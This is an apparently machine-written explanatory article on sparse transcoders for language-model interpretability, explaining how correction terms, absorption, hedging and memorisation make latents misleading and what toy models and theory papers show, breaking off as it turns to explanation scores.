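# Telling interpretable features from polysemantic correction terms in sparse transcoders

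## Transcoders, latents and correction terms

A transcoder is a neural network trained to imitate one layer of another neural network, usually a language model. It has a very large number of units, but only a few are active on any given piece of text. Researchers hope that each unit will therefore stand for one recognisable thing, such as Polish surnames or the approach of a line break, so that a person can read off what the layer computes. But training only rewards a transcoder for predicting the layer's output accurately with few active units, and a unit can improve the prediction without standing for anything. A correction term is a unit that remains after training only because it cancels errors in many unrelated contexts. Anyone who explains a model's behaviour by naming the units involved needs to tell correction terms from meaningful units, and different kinds of evidence sometimes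 conflict.

### What an MLP layer does

A standard transformer language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and holds a vector for each token's position. Each block updates that vector twice. First, an attention layer brings in information from earlier positions. Then an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer processes each position separately, adding a new vector, $\mathrm{MLP}(x)$, to the current vector $x$. To compute $\mathrm{MLP}(x)$, the layer multiplies $x$ by one matrix to get the values of several thousand neurons, applies a non-linear function, and multiplies the result by another matrix. Each neuron therefore responds to certain directions in the input and contributes one direction to the output.

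Transcoders are needed because not every neuron responds to a single concept. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) names two usual obstacles to interpreting neurons directly. They are seldom exactly zero, and they are often polysemantic, meaning active in several unrelated contexts. The common explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition. A model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it must "smear" each concept across many of them, as Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues put it in *Circuit Tracing* (2025).

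Recent evidence weakens this view of neurons. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) found that neurons are about as easy to interpret as transcoder units when the test uses only their strongest activations, but harder when it includes weaker ones. They also found that many transcoder units are near-copies of single neurons.

### How a transcoder works

The older tool for the same job is the sparse autoencoder (SAE). It has the same form as a transcoder but a different target. An SAE takes in a vector from inside the model and tries to reproduce that same vector, while a transcoder takes in the MLP layer's input and tries to produce the layer's output. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write the transcoder as two steps:

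$$z(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\mathrm{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each entry of $z$ is the activation of one latent. Many papers use the word "feature" instead, which suggests a meaning that the unit may not have. Row $i$ of $W_{\text{enc}}$ is the encoder vector $e_i$ of latent $i$, and the activation is large when the input points along it. ReLU sets negative values to zero, so most latents are inactive. Column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the decoder vector $d_i$, which the latent adds to the output in proportion to its activation. The biases $b_{\text{enc}}$ and $b_{\text{dec}}$ do not depend on the input.

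Training minimises a loss with two parts:

$$\lVert \mathrm{MLP}(x) - \mathrm{TC}(x)\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\,\lVert z(x)\rVert_1$$

The left part is the squared prediction error. The right part is the sum of the activations multiplied by a constant $\lambda$, which sets how much accuracy training gives up for sparsity.

Many newer transcoders drop the penalty. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, replace ReLU with TopK, a function that keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero, so that squared error is the only thing left to minimise. They used $k$ of 32, 64 and 128. They also introduced the skip transcoder, which has an extra linear path from input to output:

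$$f(x) = W_2\,\mathrm{TopK}(W_1 x + b_1) + W_{\text{skip}}\,x + b_2$$

The skip connection is meant to handle the part of an MLP layer's computation that is close to linear, so that latents don't need to reproduce it. Both $W_2$ and $W_{\text{skip}}$ start at zero and $b_2$ starts at the layer's average output, so at the start of training the transcoder outputs that average for every input. The linear path has no latents, and Paulo and colleagues left interpreting it to later work.

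Why predict the layer's output at all, when an SAE already gives sparse latents? Dunefsky and colleagues wanted to trace how one latent affects another across an MLP layer. With SAEs on either side of the layer, the effect runs through a great many neurons and changes with the input. An experiment on one sentence may show that a latent for Polish surnames drives some later latent, and leave open whether English surnames would drive it too. With transcoders, the direct contribution of latent $i$ to a latent $j$ in a later layer, at the same token, is

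$$z_i(x)\,(d_i \cdot e_j)$$

The term in brackets is a fixed number once training ends. Only the activation $z_i$ depends on the text.

### Measuring sparsity and accuracy

L0 is the average number of latents active per token. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (Hu, Ward et al., 2026) gives 20 to 200 as the typical range for networks that reconstruct a full layer. With TopK, the experimenter chooses L0.

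Reconstruction error usually appears as FVU, the fraction of variance unexplained. With $y$ for the layer's true output, $\hat{y}$ for the prediction and $\bar{y}$ for the average output,

$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert y - \hat{y}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert y - \bar{y}\rVert^2}$$

A perfect transcoder scores 0, and one that always outputs the average scores 1. Real transcoders have substantial error. The largest one that Ameisen and colleagues trained on Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million latents and an L0 of 235, and its normalised reconstruction error, a similar measure, was 21.7%.

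FVU counts errors in every part of the layer's output equally, whether or not later layers use that part. Replacement loss instead measures how much substituting the transcoder for the MLP layer worsens the model's predictions. Dunefsky and colleagues recorded the original model's next-token prediction loss on a large body of text, then made the substitution and recorded the loss again. On the small model Pythia-160M, Paulo and colleagues measured a loss increase of 1.23% for a plain transcoder and 0.73% for a skip transcoder, both with 32,768 latents and $k$ of 32. Some papers instead measure KL divergence, which is how far the altered model's predicted probabilities differ from the original's.

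A lower FVU does not always come with a lower KL divergence. Shabalin and Piotrowski built an alternative to the transcoder from the model's own neurons, keeping only the most active ones and training a single linear map to adjust their combined output. On Google's Gemma 3 4B, this had a lower KL divergence than transcoders but a much higher FVU. Adding extra terms reduced the FVU but did not change the KL divergence. They conclude that some of the structure transcoders capture is irrelevant to the model's behaviour. Because the comparison is between whole networks, it cannot identify which latents capture that structure, but it does show that a transcoder could learn a latent, such as a correction term, only because it reduces squared error.

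### What a correction term is, and what it is not

An interpretable feature, in the strict sense, is a latent whose activations all fit one concise description, including the weak ones. A correction term is a polysemantic latent that fits no single description, but that training keeps because it lowers reconstruction error in unrelated contexts. For example, suppose the latents active on legal text and those active on recipes both overshoot slightly in the same direction. A latent that is active on both kinds of text and writes in the opposite direction would reduce the squared error on each.

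The definition of a correction term includes a claim about why training kept the latent, which a researcher cannot see by looking at its activations. Calling a particular latent a correction term is therefore a hypothesis, and incoherent activations are only part of the evidence for it.

Two other things have confusingly similar names. One is the error node. However good a transcoder is, something is left over, and the layer's output splits exactly into

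$$y = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i z_i\,d_i + \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the leftover. Ameisen and colleagues put this leftover into their diagrams of a model's computation as an error node, which sends input to other nodes, receives none and has no interpretation. On one prompt, a disguised request for malware written in scrambled capitals, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and nobody could trace where the model's refusal came from. A correction term sits inside the sum. It has an encoder vector, a decoder vector and a list of texts on which it is active, and it makes $\varepsilon$ smaller. So a transcoder with many correction terms may look more complete than one with large error nodes, although a reader understands no more of the layer.

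The other is error correction by the language model itself. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) argues that a network which computes with more concepts than it has neurons must have some way to correct small disturbances in its activations. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, looked for such correction in six models. They rotated the vector at an early layer by a growing angle towards a chosen direction and measured how far the vector near the end of the model moved. Small rotations had little effect. The models also tolerated larger rotations towards a mixture of two meaningful directions, such as wealth and gender, than they would if only the size of the disturbance mattered. The result is summarised by an exponent $p$, which equals 2 when a model has no privileged directions and exceeds 2 when it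 does. It was about 2.3 for the meaningful directions and about 2 for random ones.

That is evidence about the language model, and it would hold even if nobody had trained a transcoder. A correction term, by contrast, makes up for the transcoder's mistakes. The two could still be hard to separate in practice, because a latent that accurately copied a noise-suppressing step of the model might also be active in unrelated contexts.

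### Meaning and faithfulness

A latent can have a clear meaning without corresponding to anything the model does, and the reverse is also possible. A transcoder is faithful when it matches the model's computation. Accurate output does not prove this. Ameisen and colleagues point out that even a transcoder with zero error on its training text might have learned a different function, which would show on unfamiliar text. There are four cases, depending on whether a latent has a clear meaning and whether it corresponds to something the model does.

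| | Matches the model's computation | Match doubtful or absent |
|---|---|---|
| **One description fits** | Latents that track position in a line | Latents for particular two-word phrases |
| **No single description fits** | A copy of a polysemantic neuron | A correction term |

Shabalin and Piotrowski give examples of latents in Gemma 3 4B that are most active at a particular character position within a line, which helps predict where the line will break. Of eight clean examples in one layer, seven follow the response curve of a single neuron, so they have a plain description and a counterpart in the model.

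Bigrams, or two-word phrases, are less straightforward. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for the latent and the neuron that best detected each of 1,500 bigrams. In about three quarters of cases, the text that most strongly activated the chosen latent contained the phrase, and this almost never happened for neurons. There is little doubt about what the latents mean, but Shabalin and Piotrowski say they are uncertain whether the model has anything that corresponds to them.

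For a faithful latent without a single meaning, take what happens when Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red". The model has no dedicated "red" neuron active in the layer they examined. Three polysemantic neurons are active instead. A latent that copied one of these exactly would be true to the model, and any short description of it would be wrong much of the time. (The actual latents there mix two to four neurons and have a cleaner meaning, which is a reason not to treat a poor match with any single neuron as proof that a latent is unfaithful.)

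Many of the latents that resemble no neuron fail to reappear when the transcoder is retrained with a different random seed, and as a group they capture little of how the layer's output responds to small changes in its input. Some of them still have clear meanings, and the ones that don't are the best candidates for correction terms.

Explanation scores such as detection and fuzzing measure how well a written description predicts where a latent is active. They can separate the rows of the table but not its columns, because a copied polysemantic neuron and a correction term may both score badly. Telling those two apart requires a comparison with the model.

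### Why it matters in an attribution graph

Researchers usually use only a few of a transcoder's latents to explain a particular behaviour, most often through an attribution graph. This is a diagram for a single prompt. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active latents, the error nodes and the model's possible next tokens, and each edge gives the size of one node's direct effect on another. Ameisen and colleagues developed the method at Anthropic, building on the attribution formula of Dunefsky and colleagues. In December 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the company's interpretability team had since shifted its focus from decomposing models completely into interpretable components to nearer-term safety work.

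A full graph can have millions of edges, so the method prunes it to the nodes with the most influence on the output. The default setting removes about 90% of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. One graph, for a prompt about an acronym, was pruned to 55 nodes. A person then labels the nodes and reads the graph as an account of what the model did. In a graph this small, one misleading latent can change the account. Correction terms may also appear in graphs more often than their share of the dictionary suggests, because a latent that is active in many unrelated contexts is more likely to be active on any given prompt.

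Ameisen and colleagues knowingly include some polysemantic latents in their graphs. In their graph for a prompt asking which sport Michael Jordan plays, one latent in a group labelled with his name is more active on the word "synergy" than on "Michael Jordan". They accept such a latent if it shares some aspect relevant to the prompt. This is reasonable if the latent copies a polysemantic neuron, because the graph then shows a step that the model takes. If the latent is a correction term, its edge towards "basketball" may reflect only the transcoder compensating for its own error. In follow-up experiments, they suppress latents and measure the effect on the model, but they usually suppress whole groups at once, so a single latent with no effect could easily go unnoticed.

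The same difficulty arises with larger selections of latents. Hu and colleagues trained transcoders on the difference between an ordinary model's MLP layers and those of a version trained to reason at length, and studied how the second model interrupts its reasoning with "Wait". They used attribution graphs to identify two kinds of latent, then selected latents of each kind by rule: 4,812 that promote a hesitation word, and 811 whose strongest activations nearly all fall at a fixed place in the prompt's formatting. Together these are about 2.5% of all the latents. Removing them cut the frequency of "wait" from 5.5 to 0.5 per thousand tokens and roughly halved the length of the responses, while changes to 50,000 random latents had smaller effects. This is good evidence that the group matters, but it doesn't show what any one latent means. The rules consider only the words a latent promotes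 or its strongest activations, so a latent can satisfy either rule and still activate more weakly in contexts unrelated to hesitation.

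## Why reconstruction training can produce correction terms

Simple arithmetic on the training loss shows when a latent with no single meaning lowers that loss, although activations alone don't show why training kept a latent. Toy models show what training does in those cases, because the experimenter knows in advance which features the latents should match.

### A latent that pays for itself

Suppose a transcoder is almost fully trained and has one spare latent. In three unrelated contexts, say legal text, recipes and chess notation, the other latents leave an error in the predicted output. To keep the numbers small, let the output have two dimensions and let the contexts be equally common. The errors, meaning the true output minus the prediction, are

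$$r_1 = (3,1), \qquad r_2 = (3,-1), \qquad r_3 = (3,0)$$

The errors in the three contexts are (3,1), (3,−1) and (3,0). Their squared lengths are 10, 10 and 9, which add up to 29. If the spare latent is active only on legal text and writes (3,1), it removes the error there and reduces the total to 19. If it is active in all three contexts and writes (3,0), the remaining errors are (0,1), (0,−1) and (0,0), and the total drops to 2. Sharing the latent reduces the loss much more, but no short description fits the shared latent.

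The contexts need nothing in common for this to work, but their errors do. Take two errors of the same length $r$ at an angle $\theta$. A latent for one of them removes $r^2$, and the best latent for both removes $r^2(1+\cos\theta)$, so sharing pays only when the angle is below 90 degrees. With many contexts, a slight overlap is enough. Cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If $n$ errors of length $r$ all have cosine similarity $\rho$ with one another, one shared latent removes

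$$r^2\,\bigl(1 + (n-1)\rho\bigr)$$

For 100 contexts and a $\rho$ of only 0.05, that is almost six times what a dedicated latent removes.

The example also depends on a shortage of latents. With three spare latents, each context could have its own, the error would fall to zero, and still only one of them would be active at a time. The error must also be absent from most other text, because otherwise the output bias $b_{\text{dec}}$ could add (3,0) everywhere without activating a latent. Finally, the encoder must be able to pick out these contexts. A single encoder vector can usually give three different inputs the same positive activation, but it may then also activate the latent on other text, where adding (3,0) increases the error.

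Reconstruction training can also favour a latent that corrects errors with no effect on the model's behaviour. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes one attempt to avoid this in SAEs by training on the KL divergence of the model's predictions instead of on reconstruction. The resulting SAEs assigned fewer latents to a direction with high variance but little effect on the output. However, when KL divergence was the only objective, the latents were unstable across random seeds.

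### When a sparsity penalty removes it

Now add the penalty from the standard loss, $\lambda$ times each activation. Decoder vectors must have length 1, since otherwise training could escape the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the decoder vectors. If a latent with decoder direction $d$ has activation $a$ in a context with error $r$, the loss there changes by

$$a^2 - 2a\,(r\cdot d) + \lambda a$$

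The best activation is $r\cdot d - \lambda/2$, or zero if that is negative. Adding up the contexts gives the latent's total saving:

$$\sum_j \max\bigl(0,\; r_j\cdot d - \lambda/2\bigr)^2$$

In the example, the shared latent saves $3(3-\lambda/2)^2$ and the latent dedicated to legal text saves $(\sqrt{10}-\lambda/2)^2$.

| Penalty $\lambda$ | Saving from the shared latent | Saving from the dedicated latent |
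|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27 | 10 |
| 2 | 12 | 4.7 |
| 4 | 3 | 1.4 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.03 |

The shared latent is the better choice until $\lambda$ reaches about 5.56. At that point the dedicated latent saves only 0.15, so a penalty strong enough to change the outcome also removes nearly all the benefit of a good latent.

The sparsity penalty removes a latent more easily when the latent is shared across more contexts. With 100 contexts, the shared latent's activation in each is only about $0.24r$, and the penalty reduces it to zero once $\lambda/2$ exceeds that value. At that point, a dedicated latent would still keep more than half its saving. Sparsity should therefore remove latents that correct a little of the error in many contexts before those that correct a lot in a few.

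Some training methods add a fixed penalty for each active latent, regardless of its activation. With a penalty of $c$, the shared latent in the three-context example lowers the loss by $27-3c$ and the dedicated one by $10-c$, so sharing lowers it more as long as $c$ is below 8.5. TopK transcoders have no penalty, but the shared latent takes one of the $k$ places in each context, displacing another latent. Ignoring interactions between latents, this still reduces the error in a context if the displaced latent was removing less than 9.

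### Absorption

Researchers can check latents against known features in a toy model, where the experimenter chooses a set of directions as the true features and makes each data point by adding up the active ones. Nobody has a list of the true features for a real model. Researchers have found several ways in which training makes latents differ from such features, mostly in experiments on SAEs.

One kind of correction term occurs when a feature always comes with another. For example, the token "short" starts with S, so the features for "short" and for "starts with S" are both active on it. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied this in *A is for Absorption*, using four features at right angles in 50 dimensions and an SAE with four latents. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When feature 1 occurred only with feature 0, the SAE showed absorption: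 the latent for feature 0 stopped activating exactly when both features were present, and the latent for feature 1 wrote both.

The sparsity penalty can favor merging two features into one latent. Suppose an input contains two orthogonal features, each of magnitude 1. Two unit-norm latents, one for each feature, reconstruct the input perfectly with a total activation of 2. A single unit-norm latent pointing along the features' sum also reconstructs it perfectly, but with an activation of $\sqrt{2}$, about 1.41, so it incurs a smaller penalty.

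The same thing happens in real models. In one SAE for Google's Gemma 2 2B, a latent that seems to detect tokens starting with S is inactive on "short", where a latent for that word is active instead. The "short" latent's decoder vector has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" direction, but its activation is about five times that of the main S latent. Chanin and colleagues found that setting the "short" latent to zero strongly reduced the model's preference for the correct first letter, but had no significant effect after they removed the S component from its decoder vector.

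They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and found more of it in wider and sparser SAEs. Their measure probably understates it, because it counts a case only if the main latent is completely inactive and one other latent clearly dominates.

Absorption does not by itself create a correction term, but it can lower a latent's explanation score. The "short" latent still has one meaning, and the S latent has one meaning with exceptions. A description of the S latent can look correct and still predict activity on those exceptions, where the latent is inactive.

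### Hedging in a narrow dictionary

*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proposes to remedy absorption by dividing the latents into nested groups and training each group to reconstruct the input on its own, so that a small first group has to learn the general features. In a toy model with parent and child features, this recovered the true features almost exactly, whereas an ordinary SAE merged them.

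*Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) points out a drawback of the remedy. The first group is in effect a narrow SAE, with fewer latents than there are features, and a latent in a narrow SAE tends to take on part of a feature that has no latent of its own. The paper calls this hedging and demonstrates it with a single latent and two orthogonal features.

| How feature 2 relates to feature 1 | What the single latent learns | Can a stronger penalty prevent it? |
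|---|---|---|
| Independent | Feature 1 only | No mixing to prevent |
| Occurs only with feature 1 | Feature 1 plus about a quarter as much of feature 2 | No |
| More likely alongside feature 1 | Feature 1 plus some of feature 2 | Yes |
| Less likely alongside feature 1 | Feature 1 minus some of feature 2 | No |

The same arithmetic as in the three-context example explains this. In the experiment where feature 2 occurred only with feature 1, feature 1 was present in 25% of inputs, and a fifth of those also contained feature 2. Ignoring the bias and the penalty, a latent that represents feature 1 perfectly leaves an average squared error of 0.050. The error is lowest, at 0.038, when the latent also includes 0.24 parts of feature 2, which is close to the quarter that the SAE learned.

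This only partly supports the idea of correction terms, because a shortage of latents is not enough to produce them. In the independent case, where the features were unrelated and at right angles, the latent did not mix them, and the output bias took on the average of feature 2 instead. The features must also tend to occur together (or apart), or the errors must overlap in direction, as they do in the three-context example.

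To look for hedging in real SAEs, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained SAE, continued training, and measured how far the old decoder vectors had moved along the directions of the new latents. They subtracted the movement expected along random directions. On Gemma 2 2B, the remaining movement fell sharply as the number of latents rose from 128 to 65,536, but never reached zero. In a separate case, they added one latent, which was active on code that links style sheets to web pages. The old latent that lost most of the new latent's direction was for "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly in such links. A latent affected by hedging still has a main meaning but also carries traces of others.

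### Too few active latents

Even an SAE with enough latents can mix features if its L0 is wrong. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built a toy model with 50 features, 11 of them active on average, and trained SAEs with an L0 of 5, 11 and 18. Only the SAE with an L0 of 11 recovered the features. At an L0 of 18 many latents were still correct, but at 5 every latent mixed features.

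To check whether this was only a failure of training, they built an SAE by hand from the true features and limited it to an L0 of 5. Its mean squared error was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the trained SAE with the wrong latents. They also prove that when L0 is below the true value, the correct dictionary is not a local minimum of the expected error, so a small step towards mixed latents always lowers the error. In a smaller model with five features, they started training at the correct dictionary with L0 set to 1.8 instead of the true value of 2, and training still moved away from that dictionary.

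In these mixtures, a latent gains a positive amount of each feature that is positively correlated with its own, and a negative amount of each feature that is negatively correlated with it. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a latent for French poetry that also contains a negative amount of "Harry Potter". Of the distortions described so far, this is the closest to a correction term, because the added part is unrelated to the latent's meaning and is there only to reduce error.

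Correcting an L0 that was too low also doesn't always fix the latents. Many stayed wrong when training started with an L0 of 2 and raised it to the correct 11, but the SAE learned the right features when L0 started at 20 and was lowered to 11.

The true L0 is unknown for real models, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso check for mixed latents indirectly, by measuring how similar the decoder vectors are to one another. Mixed latents share components, which should make their decoder vectors more similar. In SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, this similarity rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. SAEs with an L0 near 200 were also the best for classifying text from a handful of latents. Many public SAEs have an L0 under 100, which suggests they have too few active latents. This may not be true of the transcoders of Paulo and colleagues, which have 32 to 128 active latents, because they predict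 what one MLP layer adds, whereas these SAEs reconstruct vectors that combine the outputs of many layers.

### Whether the SAE results carry over to transcoders

Part of the argument for SAEs also applies to transcoders. In both, the best decoder vectors for given activations are the coefficients of a least-squares regression of the target on those activations. If a missing feature tends to be present when a latent is active, the regression adds part of that feature to the latent's decoder vector. Absorption also lowers the penalty for a transcoder, as it does for an SAE, provided that the transcoder's encoder can detect the right combinations.

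It is less clear whether hedging also mixes a transcoder's encoder. In the SAE experiments, hedging changed the encoder and decoder about equally, which is natural when both work in the same space. A transcoder's encoder reads a different vector from the one its decoder writes, so the decoder could be mixed without the encoder being equally mixed. The latent could then be active in only one kind of context but still write a mixture.

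In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a small language model on children's stories, with 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer but only 8 active per token. These neurons are far easier to interpret than those of an ordinary model, and each one's contribution to the output is known, so they can serve as the true features in a direct comparison. Korznikov and colleagues then trained an SAE and a transcoder on one layer, both with 8,192 latents and an L0 of 8.

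The average cosine similarity between each neuron and its most similar decoder vector was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the SAE. The transcoder did much better, but its vectors were still far from matching the neurons, even with the right width and L0. Halving the L0 to 4 lowered the transcoder's score to 0.661. This is consistent with the wrong-L0 results for SAEs, but the drop is modest, and the measure doesn't show whether the latents had mixed correlated features.

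Their second experiment is even closer to the three-context example. They trained a layer of 1,024 ordinary neurons to reproduce the output of the 8,192 sparse ones, using squared error alone. The new layer is in effect a transcoder that is too narrow and has no sparsity constraint. Each new neuron drew most of its activity from about 150 original ones. One combined neurons for the words "own", "they", "together" and "upon", which had promoted quite different continuations. The new neurons' weights also resembled averages of the weights they had merged, with a cosine similarity of about 0.60, compared with 0.15 for a shuffled comparison.

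The experiment shows that squared error and a shortage of units can produce polysemantic units in a model of real text. It had no sparsity constraint, so it doesn't show how many of these units would remain in a sparse transcoder. Neurons that tended to be active together were more likely to merge, so the result is partly due to hedging.

*A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) reports another test, in which transcoders did worse than SAEs. The test used artificial data generated from 1,000 known features and counted how many had a close match among the encoder vectors. A TopK SAE recovered 84.9% of the features and a transcoder 23.6%. These results don't necessarily contradict those of Korznikov and colleagues, who compared decoder vectors and used a real MLP layer. In the artificial data, the input and the target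 are both simple sums of the same features, so the transcoder has no non-linear computation to imitate. The activation function also matters a great deal in this test, since an SAE with ReLU recovered none of the features.

### Matching the output by another mechanism

Training can also produce latents that are clear but unfaithful. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, shows this for a layer that computes the absolute value of each of its inputs. Two ReLU neurons per input are enough:

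$$|x_i| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

The transcoder found this solution when trained on random inputs. Olah then made a single input, $p = (1,1,1,0,0,\ldots)$, appear in about 5% of the training data. The transcoder learned a new latent that is active on $p$ and writes $p$, even though the layer itself processes $p$ like any other input. The latents for the three separate inputs were no longer active on $p$.

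As in absorption, memorisation reduces the number of active latents. Representing $p$ takes three ordinary latents but only one memorised latent. Olah found that such latents form only when there is both repeated data and pressure for sparsity, and that the product of the two controls whether they form. Reconstruction error cannot reveal the memorisation because the output is correct on the repeated input.

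Olah proposes using the Jacobian, the matrix showing how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. In the absolute-value layer, each output depends only on its own input, but on the repeated point the memorised latent makes each of the three outputs depend on all three inputs. Penalising the difference between the layer's Jacobian and the transcoder's removed the memorised latent, although some of the other latents stayed slightly distorted. Shabalin and Piotrowski compare the Jacobians of real transcoders and MLP layers. Olah advises against matching the Jacobian perfectly, because superposition probably blurs a real layer's Jacobian, and presents the note as preliminary work to be read with low confidence.

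Another toy model concerns cross-layer transcoders, the kind that Ameisen and colleagues use for attribution graphs. A latent in one of these reads the input of one layer and can write to the output of that layer and every later one. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a paper for the 2026 ICML conference, tests them on a small network with four true-or-false inputs. The first layer checks whether exactly one of $a$ and $b$ is true, and whether exactly one of $c$ and $d$ is true. The second layer checks whether both tests succeeded:

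$$(a \;\mathrm{XOR}\; b)\;\mathrm{AND}\;(c \;\mathrm{XOR}\; d)$$

The cross-layer transcoder reproduced the output of both layers perfectly, but none of its second-layer latents was ever active. Instead, eight first-layer latents acted as a lookup table: they activated on combinations of inputs and wrote the final answer directly. A circuit drawn from these latents therefore shows one step instead of the network's two. Separate transcoders for each layer, trained on the same network, kept both steps.

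The sparsity penalty favours letting an active latent write to a later layer over activating a second latent there, because the extra write adds little to the penalty. If the penalty depends on the combined length of a latent's decoder vectors, writing equally to $N$ layers incurs about $\sqrt{N}$ times the penalty of writing to one, whereas using $N$ separate latents would incur $N$ times the penalty.

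Real models show signs of similar behaviour. When Gemma 2 2B completes a passage of the MIT software licence with the word "sell", separate transcoders show a general mechanism for present-tense verbs and some memorisation, while a cross-layer transcoder shows almost pure memorisation. Nobody knows the model's true circuit here, so the cross-layer version could be correct.

In both toy models, the misleading latents can be described exactly, for example as "this particular input". They are not correction terms, and a good explanation score would not show that they are misleading.

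### What the theory papers prove

The toy results don't show whether mixed latents are the best solution to the training problem or a worse solution where training gets stuck. The theory papers show that either can happen.

Tang and colleagues treat SAEs, transcoders and related models as one optimisation problem. They show that when there are more latents than features, some solutions have zero reconstruction error but recover none of the true features. They then look at suboptimal solutions that are hard to leave. Their smallest example has two features, (1,0) and (0,1), and two latents. One latent is active on both features and writes (½, ½), and the other is never active. The total error is 1, though using a separate latent for each feature would bring it to 0. Changing only the decoder can't reduce the error, and neither can changing only the encoder as long as the first latent stays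 active on both features. They call this a spurious partial minimum and prove that one exists for every way of dividing the features among the latents that gives at least one latent two or more features, provided that an encoder can produce the division.

This matters because there are enough latents here and one goes unused, whereas the shared latent in the three-context example disappears once there are enough. But the theorem does not rule out escape, because training changes the encoder and decoder together and can leave a point that it could not leave by changing only one of them. In the two-feature example, a latent that handles only one feature also leaves an error of 1, so training could move from the mixed latent to a single-feature one without the loss rising. Something would still have to make the inactive latent active. In an SAE for Llama 3.1 8B, Tang and colleagues found that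 resetting inactive latents during training lowered the final loss. Their proofs also assume that features are so rare that they hardly ever occur together, which excludes most of the correlations behind hedging.

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, asks what a dictionary must look like if training has succeeded. One condition concerns features that the dictionary leaves out. Let $u$ be the direction of a missing feature, $s$ its strength on each data point minus its average strength, and $\sigma_s^2$ the variance of $s$. With the penalty constant written as before, the dictionary is stable only if every latent's decoder vector $d$ satisfies

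$$\frac{\lambda}{2\sigma_s^2}\, s_{\min} \;\le\; -\,d\cdot u \;\le\; \frac{\lambda}{2\sigma_s^2}\, s_{\max}$$

where $s_{\min}$ and $s_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest values of $s$ on the data where that latent is inactive. A missing feature that varies widely while the latent is inactive makes the range wide, and the dictionary can leave it in the error. Now let the latent be for "dog" and the missing feature be "labrador". Whenever "dog" is inactive there is no labrador, so $s$ has only one value and the range shrinks to a single negative number. Even a labrador direction at right angles to the "dog" latent, with $d\cdot u = 0$, fails the condition. The best dictionary has to add some "labrador" to "dog", as happened in the one-latent hedging experiment.

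The range also widens with $\lambda$, so a stronger penalty lets the dictionary leave more in the error. A related result is that adding new latents lowers the loss only if some data point has an error longer than $\lambda/2$. In the three-context example the longest error is $\sqrt{10}$, so new latents can lower the loss only when $\lambda$ is below about 6.32, which is exactly where the dedicated latent stops lowering the loss.

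Dorrell also considers the case of unlimited latents, where one optimal solution gives each data point its own latent, except that points in the same direction from the bias can share one. Greater width therefore removes the shortage of latents that favours correction terms, but moves the dictionary towards memorised data points like the one in Olah's model.

These results are for SAE-like dictionaries with freely chosen activations, not for transcoders, and the conditions are necessary rather than sufficient. Dorrell tested a related condition, on how pairs of latents may overlap, in a real SAE for GPT-2 small. Among about 3,700 latents, Dorrell found no violations on text like the training data but some on French, German and code. This suggests that at least some of SAEs' odd behaviour comes from the objective, which longer or better training would not change.

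### From toy models to language models

Toy models are useful because their true features are known, but this is also their main weakness as evidence. Nearly all of these experiments assume that a layer's activity is a sum of fixed directions, one for each feature. If real layers don't work this way, there may be no correct dictionary for a latent to deviate from. Korznikov and colleagues use a language model, which avoids artificial data, but its MLP layers are sparse by design, much like a transcoder, and this five-layer model learns little beyond grammar, characters and simple plots.

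Toy models also can't show how common correction terms are in real models, because that depends on how many features a layer has, how often they occur together, and how much the leftover errors overlap in direction. The experimenter sets these values in a toy model, but nobody knows them for a real one. Small changes in them can reverse the outcome. For example, a stronger penalty removed hedging between positively correlated features but not between negatively correlated ones.

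In a real transcoder, researchers have to rely on signs that don't require knowing the true features. One sign is whether repeated training runs find the same latents, which *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses to define when an SAE's solution is identifiable. Other signs come from comparing latents with the model's own weights. The most common test is an explanation score.

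## How explanation scores test a latent

An explanation score should be high for a latent that stands for one thing and low for a correction term, because no short description predicts where a correction term is active. Researchers developed these scores for neurons and SAE latents, but computing them requires only texts and activations, so they also work for transcoder latents.

### From activations to a score

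*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) introduced the approach, using GPT-4 to describe GPT-2's neurons and test the descriptions. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) presented an open-source version for large SAEs. It has three steps.

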